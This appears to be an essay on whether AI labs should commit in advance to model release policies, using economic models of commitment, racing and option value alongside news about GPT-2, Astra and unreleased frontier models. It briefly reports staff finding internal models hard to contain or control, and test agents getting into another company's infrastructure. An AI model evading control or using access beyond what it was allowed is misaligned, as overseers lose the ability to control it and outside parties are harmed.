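# Should AI labs publicly commit in advance to release policies they may later find unsafe?

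## What it means to commit to a release policy in advance

An AI lab's release policy is its rule for who gets access to a model, in what form and when. A lab can decide this for each model after training and testing it, or it can announce a rule that covers models it has not yet built. Some labs have promised to publish future models for anyone to download, and some have promised not to train or deploy a model until stated safeguards are in place. In both cases the lab makes the promise before it knows what the model will be able to do, and it may later learn something that makes the promise look unsafe to keep.

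By late 2026 this had become a practical problem. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that both companies hold models far more powerful than anything they have made public, and that staff have found these models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. A middle option is to keep future frontier models, the most capable of their time, for use inside the company. Outsiders might then get only narrow products for science, mathematics or business that draw on a strong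 model without opening its full power. Both companies did something similar in the early deployments of their most capable models, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026).

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed a premise of the debate, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic also said that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts the company, and that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for a recent model for security reasons. The article's sources are anonymous and it gives little detail about the tests, so it is better evidence of what staff believe than of how dangerous the models are.

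Suppose a lab in this position had promised in November 2025 to publish the weights of its best model within a year. Weights are the learned parameters, and once they were published anyone could download, run and modify them. The lab would now have to publish a model that its own staff think they cannot control, or break its word. A promise to let the public use the model through the lab's own servers would give the lab more flexibility, because it could add filters, or offer a narrow product and argue that this kept the promise. A lab that had promised to hold back any model without adequate safeguards could keep its word by not releasing the model, though the promise might not cover its own engineers' daily use of it.

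### The forms of release and which of them a lab can undo

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described release as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or through an API (an interface through which other software sends requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open, where the training data and other components are public too. Moving along the gradient makes outside research and audits easier and makes risks harder to control. For promises made in advance, the main differences are these:

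| Form of release | Where the weights are | What the lab can still do | Can the lab undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | On machines the lab controls | Change, restrict or shut down the model | Yes, apart from harm already done |
| Hosted access, including APIs | On servers the lab controls | Filter, monitor, block users, withdraw the model | Yes, apart from what users have already obtained |
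| Staged release | Depends on the stage | Stop before the next stage | Until a stage that publishes weights |
| Open weights | On anyone's machines | Publish a new version and urge people to use it | No |

A commitment that covers only external deployment leaves out a good deal, because a lab can use a model extensively without releasing it. Anthropic used an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps on its own), and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Unreleased models can also affect systems outside the lab. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes agents under test at OpenAI getting into another company's infrastructure. Switching off such a model does not undo what it has already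 done. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

With hosted access, the lab keeps the weights. The researcher Toby Shevlane called the careful version of this "structured access". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea as offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor what people do and revoke access. Users who lose access still keep the outputs they have collected, and some may have trained their own model to imitate those outputs, a technique known as distillation.

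Staged release spreads the decision over time. In 2019, OpenAI released four successively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months, and used the intervals to study possible harms with outside partners. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, tried offering hosted access first and releasing the weights later, but someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to Solaiman, which ended the staged release early. Governments can also set the stages. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let the government approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A lab that had promised broad access by a fixed date would have had to either break its promise or refuse the request.

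A lab that releases a model's weights immediately loses most of its control over the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes these losses. The developer can no longer see who runs the model, spot patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. It can publish a fix, but downstream developers decide whether to install it. Users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, and share the result. Even well-meant fine-tuning on ordinary data sometimes weakens safeguards. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

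*Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, since someone who can download a model may not be able to use it. The largest models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier open weights to come mainly from well-resourced actors. That leaves fewer people to worry about, but the lab still has no control over any of them.

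### What labs promise and how firmly

A lab can promise to release a model or to hold it back until its risks are reduced, and OpenAI has done both. In September 2026, it said it would soon make its Astra model broadly available, with the strongest cybersecurity capabilities limited at first to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Its *Preparedness Framework*, a published set of rules for severe risks, says that OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

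Other promises concern only procedure. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and sharing what they learned about safety. Ee and O'Brien point out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies promised to release weights "only when intended" without saying how they would decide when to release them, and did not say how red-teaming results would affect decisions to deploy. A lab could honour all of these commitments and still release any model it liked. Such promises rarely force a lab to make a dangerous release, but they also rarely prevent one by themselves.

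Promises also differ in how firmly they bind. The loosest is a statement of intent. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had always said it would take action if capabilities outstripped safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He didn't specify which capabilities or what action, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the promise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, is only a little firmer. It says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. But it describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

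A published policy also fixes who decides and how. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The framework also contains if-then commitments, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as rules for what must happen when a predefined condition is met. The report says AI developers' safety frameworks typically take this form. A condition can release the lab from its promise, but it also gives outsiders something to check.

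A legal duty is the firmest form of commitment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but the two laws impose duties. OpenAI also keeps the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, which includes practices that go beyond the law, so a reader has to look closely to see which of the company's promises a regulator could act on.

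OpenAI applied its conditional promise to Astra. The framework has a second threshold, "Critical", at which the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold. The announcement followed early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and an incident involving Hugging Face. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first. Four weeks later, OpenAI delayed a further version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had paused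 training of its most advanced models the week before.

OpenAI held back even while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But its own leadership judges whether it has "sufficiently" minimised a risk, and by August the company was saying it needed a broader approach than the framework provided. The written promise mattered, though it is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from it and how much from alarm over events that summer.

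### The asymmetry between releasing and holding back

Tse and colleagues make the central point that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close a model once it is open. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues had already noted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open release has no "undo" function.

A lab that keeps a promise to publish a model's weights cannot undo the release, whereas a lab that keeps a promise to withhold them can usually still release the model later if the fears prove exaggerated or defences improve. Seger and colleagues expect some models to be too risky to open at first but safe to open later, once society is more resilient and safety mechanisms are better.

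A lab that breaks a promise to publish a model's weights can still publish them later, but a lab that publishes weights after promising to withhold them cannot undo the release. Hosted access falls between these cases because the lab can withdraw the model, though doing so causes some disruption for people who have built on it.

Labs need not promise only restraint, because delay also causes losses that can't be undone, such as research that outsiders could not do in the meantime. Tse and colleagues list many benefits of open weights, from independent audits to use in places where sensitive data must stay on the premises, and they cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. Some users also want releases to be permanent. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model, for example, need not worry that the developer will change its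 mind. And withholding weights preserves the choice of whether to release them only while they stay secure, as Stability AI discovered.

### Why a lab may regret its promise

The most important reason here that a lab may regret promising to release a model is that tests later show the model can do something harmful or its safeguards do not hold. The promise then commits the lab to a release it now considers unsafe. Had the lab known this at the start, it would have made a different promise, and many of the people who relied on the original one would probably have agreed.

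A lab may regret a release commitment for commercial reasons rather than safety ones. Publishing weights may give away a product that the lab could have sold, and holding a model back may cost it revenue while competitors sign up customers. A promise that the lab breaks whenever keeping it becomes expensive is worth little to those who rely on it, since they wanted protection against exactly that. Outsiders often cannot tell commercial motives from safety concerns, because a lab that wants to keep a valuable model to itself can cite safety, and a lab that wants to sell a risky one can call its safeguards sufficient. Observers have explained Meta's retreat from open weights in both ways. Lab employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

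Rivals can also make a promise pointless. Özcan and colleagues warn that when one company judges a model too dangerous to open, another can publish it with minimal evaluation. The first company's restraint then protects few people. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its commitment to pause. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a related case involving terms of use. The US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models after a dispute about safety limits, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

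The strength of this reason depends on what the rival has released. If equally capable weights are already public, neither withholding nor publishing a similar model achieves much. If the rival is only expected to release something soon, the lab that goes first creates the danger it says it cannot prevent. The models Mills describes are far stronger than anything either company has made public, so neither can yet say that the other has released an equivalent.

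## What a believed promise gains a lab and everyone else

Developers choose which models to build on, and rival labs decide how fast to move, based on what they expect a lab to do later. If they believe the lab's release promise, they may act in ways that help the lab. The lab could avoid regretting a promise by deciding about each model only after testing it, but even a perfect decision would then come too late to influence those choices.

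### Why a sensible plan can unravel

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Someone announces the plan that is best for them, but by the time they have to carry it out, a different plan is better. In the classic treatment, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) call a policy consistent if the policymaker makes the best choice in each period, taking past decisions as given and expecting to choose in the same way later. They show that such a policy typically produces a worse result than a rule set at the start.

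One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best response is to protect them with expensive dams. People know this, so they build, and the government then builds the dams. If the government could firmly rule out dams, it would never need them, because nobody rational would move in. Another example is patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

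The proof needs only two periods. The policymaker chooses π₁ and then π₂, the public chooses x₁ and then x₂, and S measures how well things turn out. People look ahead, so their early choice x₁ depends partly on the later policy π₂. A policymaker who decides afresh in the second period picks the π₂ at which

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan made at the start has to satisfy a longer condition:

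(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on people's earlier choices. By the second period, x₁ is in the past, so the policymaker ignores this effect. The two conditions agree only if people's earlier choices do not depend on the later policy or do not matter to the result.

Suppose a lab promises to publish the weights of its next model, and developers must decide beforehand whether to build tools for it. Building costs them 4 and brings in 10 if the lab publishes the weights, or 1 if it doesn't. The lab earns 6 if developers build and it publishes, 9 if they build and it keeps the model closed, and 3 if nobody builds and it sells a closed model. Once developers have built, the lab earns more by keeping the model closed, so it does. Developers can foresee this and expect to lose 3 by building, so they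 don't build, and the lab earns 3. If the lab could bind itself to publish, developers would build and gain 6, and the lab would earn 6, twice what it earns otherwise. It would give up the chance to earn 9, but it could only have earned that if developers had failed to foresee that it would keep the model closed.

Nobody in this story is short-sighted or learns anything new, which limits what the argument can show about safety. A lab that closes its best model because closing pays better is a textbook case of time inconsistency, but the simple example doesn't cover a lab that closes it because tests found a danger. Kydland and Prescott note that a plan can allow for uncertainty by making each decision depend on what people later observe. Their argument therefore favours binding rules, but such rules can still let a lab respond to dangers it discovers later.

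### Giving up a choice on purpose

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* how losing a choice can strengthen someone's position. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying any more than $16,000 would then leave him worse off than not buying. If the seller can see the bet, he has to either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

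The lab in the example can do the same thing. Suppose it signs contracts that make it pay 4 if it fails to publish. Closing the model would now bring in 9 minus 4, or 5, which is less than the 6 from publishing. Developers who read the contracts can see that the lab no longer gains by closing the model, so they build. The contracts also help managers resist investors who press them to close the model, because they can truthfully answer that closing it would earn less.

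But Schelling's conditions are demanding. The other side has to see and understand the commitment, or whoever made it has given up flexibility for nothing. If someone stakes their reputation on a promise, both the promise and the outcome have to be public. Ambiguous wording weakens a promise because someone who wants to escape it can reinterpret it. The seller might also pay the third party to cancel the bet, which Schelling suggests would be harder if the bet were with many people. Similarly, a lab that has promised weights to one commercial partner can buy its way out more easily than one that has promised them to thousands of developers.

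Schelling was writing largely about threats and about bargains in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A threat that works never has to be carried out, but when a release promise works, developers rely on it and the lab must then publish the model, possibly when it would much rather not.

### Costs already paid and costs that fall due later

Outsiders have two main ways to tell a serious promise from talk. The political scientist James Fearon described both, for governments in a crisis, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader can sink costs by doing something that is expensive whatever happens next, such as mobilising troops. A leader can also tie their own hands by making a public commitment that the audience at home will punish them for abandoning.

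For a lab, sunk costs might include money spent on software for outside developers, or sales it gave up by waiting. These costs are evidence of what the lab values, since a lab that planned to close its models would have little reason to accept them. But they don't change the later decision. If the lab in the example spends 2 on developer software, it earns 4 from publishing and 7 from closing, so closing still earns it 3 more. Only a cost that the lab incurs by breaking its promise can remove the incentive to close.

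In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A lab that ties its hands similarly risks having to go through with a release it would rather stop. Leaders in the model also never bluff, but Fearon acknowledges that this reasoning does not seem to hold in every real crisis, so a lab may be insincere even when it makes a promise that would be damaging to break.

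CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Alongside tied hands and sunk costs, it listed installment costs, which the sender incurs over time, such as ongoing verification of AI systems. It also listed reducible costs, which the sender incurs up front but can later offset, such as investment in more interpretable models. One case study covered the release of large language models, including Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

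Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 but released it only after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. CSET interpreted the delay as a costly signal. It argued that by waiting until another company had a comparable product out, Anthropic showed that it wanted no part in the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off (quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly said that the company feared starting an arms race, as NDTV reported, and that it lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. CSET's comparison of the two companies was awkward for OpenAI because Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on its board, and it led to a confrontation between her and Sam Altman.

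CSET's reading is doubtful. Anthropic had made no public promise to wait, so its delay could not reassure a rival in the way Schelling describes. OpenAI heard a rumour instead. According to a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail in June 2026, Altman heard in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get a competing product out as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. It had earlier considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, so the rumour seems to have brought the race forward by about four months. The delay also created no penalty for Anthropic if it released its next model early. It is fair evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up money for caution in 2022, but weak evidence of what it would do later.

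Anthropic held back a model much more visibly in April 2026. It published a 244-page system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, but did not plan to release the model to the public because of its cybersecurity capabilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how selected technology partners got access so that defenders could prepare. This time rivals and customers could see what Anthropic was giving up. But the decision covered only one finished model and did not restrict what the company could do with the next.

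### Who acts on a release promise

Developers have the most obvious stake. With open weights, they can invest in adapting a model, and can plan for its successors if they expect the lab to keep publishing them. Developers who use hosted access need to trust that the lab will keep the model available. If they doubt it, they may spend time making their product work with several suppliers, or settle for a weaker model they can run themselves.

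Staff rely on promises when they choose an employer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that researchers prefer organisations that let them publish, partly because publications build their reputation with other employers. He thinks this matters most to the most capable young researchers, who gain the most from showing their skill. A lab can therefore recruit better people by promising openness, whether or not it cares about the public benefit. Once researchers join, the lab has less reason to keep the promise, though they can still resign.

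Donors have less protection. Someone who wants to speed up research for everyone's benefit may prefer to fund a lab that promises to publish. Bostrom thinks this is plausibly the better use of a donor's money, at least for theoretical work. But he also cites an economic model in which such gifts can slow progress by crowding out commercial research. If the lab later decides to keep its research private, the donor has paid for work that the public will not get, and may be unable to recover the money.

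Regulators may respond to a promise by leaving a lab alone. Fortune (2026) observed in March that, with the US government doing little to regulate AI, the world had in effect been relying on the industry to regulate itself. If a government puts off legislation because it trusts the labs' voluntary commitments, its policy works only as far as the labs comply. If it legislates later, it cannot apply the law to weights that a lab has already published.

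### When a promise slows a rival

A lab's promise to hold back may benefit its rivals, or they may exploit it, depending on what they want most. The table gives invented payoffs for two labs, A and B, in two situations. In one, each lab would rather be slow and safe than first, as long as its rival also waits. In the other, each lab wants to be first whatever its rival does.

| What the labs do | Payoffs (A, B) if both prefer to wait together | Payoffs (A, B) if both prefer to be first |
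|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| A holds back, B releases early | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases early, B holds back | 3, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Both release early | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

When both labs prefer to wait together, B's best choice depends on what it expects A to do. If A waits, B earns 4 by waiting and 3 by releasing early. If A releases early, B earns 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing early. B should therefore wait only if it thinks A is at least 50% likely to wait. Without a promise, two labs that both want to be careful can end up racing because neither trusts the other to wait. If A promises to wait and B believes it, B can safely wait too, and both labs earn 4 instead of the 2 they would get by racing.

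When each lab prefers releasing first to waiting together, the same promise fails. If A waits, B earns 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting too, so it releases early. A's promise changes the outcome from 1 each to 0 for A and 4 for B. Both labs would still gain if each could commit to waiting on condition that the other did the same.

In June 2026, Anthropic indicated that it would not pause alone and that any slowdown would need worldwide coordination to keep the "least cautious" from catching up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. That concern is reasonable if rivals would go ahead regardless, but much weaker if they are hurrying mainly because they expect Anthropic to hurry. A lab cannot easily tell from outside which is true of its rivals. OpenAI, for example, may have rushed to launch ChatGPT because it wanted to be first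 whatever Anthropic did, or only because it had no reason to think Anthropic would wait.

### How early competing labs release

A formal model by Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, shows how the fear of coming second can speed up both labs. Two firms start developing at the same moment, and each chooses when to release. Quality rises with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the harm that a release does to society falls as quality rises. Whoever releases first takes a share α of the market, which is more than half. Later profits count for less than earlier ones. A firm that releases at time t therefore earns

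e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s,

where r is the discount rate, v(q(t)) is the value to customers of the quality reached by then, and s is the firm's market share. The harm does not appear in the firm's profit at all.

In a numerical example, Qi sets α at 0.7, r at 0.1 and quality at 1 − e^(−t), which approaches 1. A firm with no competitor would release at t = 2.40. Two competitors cannot both wait that long, because either could release slightly sooner and take 70% of the market instead of 50%. They would keep undercutting each other until the release date falls to t = 0.38, when taking 70% of the market with a crude product is worth no more than waiting until 2.40 and taking 30% with a good one.

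| Arrangement | Release time | Quality, as a share of the maximum | Welfare of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.38 | 32% | −0.59 |
| Tax equal to the harm | 0.78 | 54% | 0.11 |
| Credible promises by both firms | 2.40 | 91% | 0.70 |
| Minimum quality standard set at the best level | 2.64 | 93% | 0.71 |

Credible promises benefit society almost as much as the ideal standard does. Promises that can't be enforced achieve nothing, because both firms ignore them and release at 0.38. Cooperation is harder to sustain when the first firm takes more of the market, and firms release earlier when they have more competitors.

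Qi considers promises that both firms make, but the same equations cover a firm that binds itself alone. If A cannot release before 2.40, B no longer has to fear that A will release first. B then does best to release just before 2.40 and take 70% of the market. In the model's units, B earns 0.50 and A earns 0.21, compared with 0.15 each if they race and 0.36 each if both bind themselves. A gives up the lead but still earns more than in a race because it has a mature product to sell. Each firm would rather have the other make the promise, so both could end up waiting. The arrangement would fail if there were a third firm that had promised nothing, since it and B would race each other while A waited. Anthropic has a similar worry about the least cautious lab.

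The figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate how early real labs release. Qi points out that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models within two weeks in November 2025, as the theoretical model would predict. This suggests that labs watch each other closely, but not that any of the releases came too soon. A more serious limitation is that the theoretical model assumes AI models become safer as they improve. That fits a product that needs more debugging or stronger safeguards, but not an AI model that becomes dangerous because further training has made it good at breaking into computers. In that case, a promise to wait helps only if the lab uses the time to reduce the risk.

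### What a promise of openness does to a race

A promise to release can also change how rivals behave, and Bostrom's main concern was that openness would make them race harder. A developer that is far ahead can pause to work on safety and still finish first, but sharing its source code and scientific results shrinks its lead. Near the arrival of very advanced AI, the race might become so close that any lab using a safety method that caused a delay or limited performance would lose. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a related race and finds that more teams, and more enmity between them, can increase the danger of an AI disaster, especially when taking risks matters more to success than skill.

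Bostrom objected to some kinds of openness, but he thought that openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run. A lab can therefore promise to publish its safety research without promising to publish its models, which would help competitors more.

In the LessWrong post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, jessicata (2024) guesses that open models reduce racing between labs, if they affect it at all. A customer who can use a good model for free will pay a closed lab only for whatever its model does better, so labs have less to earn by spending heavily on a new one. But in Qi's model, which includes this loss of revenue, a leading firm that expects a slower competitor to publish an open model releases sooner, to make money before the free alternative arrives. The two arguments are compatible, because open models could make labs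 less willing to start expensive projects and also quicker to release those they have already paid for. The effect also depends heavily on which lab promises to release its weights. The leaders gain little from the weights of a lab that trails them, but a leading lab that releases its own weights can lose the lead that would have let it be cautious.

### Whether reputation is enough

All these gains depend on a broken promise harming the lab, and for most release promises the main harm is to its reputation. That may be a weak deterrent. If customers choose whichever model works best, a lab with a strong model can break its promise and keep most of its business. When Anthropic weakened its safety policy in 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. If a lab made safety commitments mainly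 for marketing, it would drop them as soon as they lost more business than they attracted.

Some customers do reward a company for standing firm. DT Next's *For OpenAI’s Altman, Anthropic’s Amodei competition getting deeply personal* reports that when Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a dispute with the Pentagon, downloads of the Claude app soared and it reached first place in Apple's App Store. But that dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not about a promise to release or withhold one, and downloading an app takes little money or effort.

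A better reason to take reputation seriously is that a lab also depends on developers and researchers, who follow its conduct closely and whom it will need again for its next model. They can punish a broken promise even if most users never hear of it, but only if they can tell that the lab broke it. They can easily check a promise to release open weights by seeing whether the weights are available to download. If a lab instead promises to hold a model back until its safeguards are adequate, outsiders can see the release but can rarely judge the safeguards. Reputation therefore puts the most pressure on a lab to keep a promise to release weights, a step it cannot undo.

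## What is lost by promising before the risks are known

A lab that feels bound to publish a model's weights gives up the chance to act on what it learns from testing. Economists worked out how to value that kind of chance in the 1970s, in work on forests and motorways.

### Why a good bet can be worth postponing

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied decisions that permanently destroy something. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. A planner might build the road if its estimated average benefit exceeds its estimated average cost. Henry proved that planners who reason this way build too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore that leaving the forest standing keeps the option to build later.

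The value of keeping the choice open is now usually called option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm deciding whether to build a factory for $800, which it can't recover. The factory would make one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100, so building now earns the firm an expected $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the opportunity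 is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more, even though the firm gives up a year of sales and half the time never builds.

Waiting isn't always better. If the factory cost less than $642, the sales lost by waiting would matter more than the risk of a bad investment, and the firm should build at once. Pindyck also mentions firms that cannot wait because a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm.

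Dixit and Pindyck developed this into a general theory of investment in a 1994 book. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compared their theory with the earlier work on the environment. Suppose someone has not yet acted and will learn a fact θ before the second period. B₂(1, θ) is the benefit in that period from acting, B₂(0, θ) is the benefit from not acting, and E means the average over everything θ might turn out to be. The option value is then

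E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The first term is the value of learning θ and then choosing. The second is the value of choosing now, based only on averages. The difference cannot be negative, because someone who learns θ can always ignore it and make the choice they would have made without it. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because people learn by waiting. A lab that delayed a release for a year and learned nothing would lose a year of benefits.

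### What the promise costs in a worked example

Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings society 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it in either period causes a loss of 150 units. Between the two periods, the lab finishes tests that show for certain whether the model is dangerous.

If the lab publishes now, it gets 20 in benefits and an expected loss of 15, for a net gain of 5, which is better than never publishing. But if it waits, it can publish only if the model proves safe, which gives it a 90% chance of earning 10 in the second period, an expected value of 9.

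Now suppose the lab promises today to publish in the second period whatever the test results. It gets a benefit of 10 and the same expected loss of 15, for a net value of −5. The promise leaves it 14 worse off than waiting and then choosing. In general the difference is p(L − b), where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, L is the loss if it is, and b is the benefit of one period of release. The promise changes the outcome only when testing reveals a danger, and in that case the lab causes a loss of 150 to gain a benefit of 10.

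Real tests miss some dangerous models. If they catch only half, a lab that waits will publish 95% of the time, including the 5% of the time that it unknowingly publishes a dangerous model. Waiting is then worth 2, the expected benefit of 9.5 minus the expected harm of 7.5.

| What the lab does | Value if tests catch every dangerous model | Value if tests catch half |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes now | 5 | 5 |
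| Waits, then publishes unless tests find a danger | 9 | 2 |
| Promises now to publish in period two regardless | −5 | −5 |
| Promises now never to publish | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the promise to publish, compared with waiting and choosing | 14 | 7 |

The lab loses less by promising when the tests are poor, but only because the freedom it gives up is worth less. Waiting a full period is better than publishing at once only if the tests catch at least about 71% of dangerous models. A short delay is much easier to justify. If the tests that catch half of dangerous models took only a tenth of a period, waiting for them would be worth 10.55, about twice the value of publishing at once.

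Fisher argues that the environmental and investment versions of option value are equivalent, but although they follow the same logic, they don't always give the same number. If the tests are perfect, Dixit and Pindyck's measure gives 4, which is what the lab gains by waiting instead of making its best choice today. Arrow and Fisher's measure gives 9, which is what the tests are worth to a lab that has already decided not to publish in the first period. The lab loses more than either amount by promising, because it then has to publish in the second period, which it would refuse to do even without test results. Publishing that late brings only one period of benefits, which is too little to justify the risk.

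The example leaves out what people gain by relying on the promise. The tools that developers build in advance might well be worth more than 14. The example also assumes that the lab uses its freedom for the public good, which some labs may not do. A lab that makes a promise about a model it hasn't designed yet has to guess p and L. If the chance of danger turns out to be 20%, the loss from the promise is 28.

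### GPT-2 and the nine-month wait

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is an early case of a lab delaying a full release to learn more about the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says the company worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In May it also published samples of text from all four versions so that others could train software to detect text generated by the model.

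OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but no direct misuse. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and the talk had died down by mid-May. OpenAI attributed most of the talk to press coverage of its own announcement. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring would probably miss skilled groups such as state agencies, and they knew that several governments had experimented with language models, including GPT-2.

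In Arrow and Fisher's theory, information arrives with time whether or not anyone acts. Much of what OpenAI learned, however, came from publishing the smaller models and seeing what people did with them. A lab can learn a lot this way that internal tests would not reveal, but it cannot take back the models it has published. The method also works only if results from the small model help predict what will happen with the large one.

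Waiting much longer would not have been useful. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, set out to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because anyone motivated enough could reproduce the results.

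The delay was not necessarily a mistake just because the feared misuse did not appear. In the worked example, waiting is the right choice even though the tests find nothing wrong nine times out of ten. A better criticism is that nine months was a long time to withhold a useful model whose dangers were fairly modest. People were already using the smaller versions to complete code and correct grammar. But OpenAI could still change its plans, and it had said that examples of real misuse would affect the timing of its releases. If it had promised in February to publish all four versions by November, it would have had to break that promise to stop the last release, whatever it learned in between.

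### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

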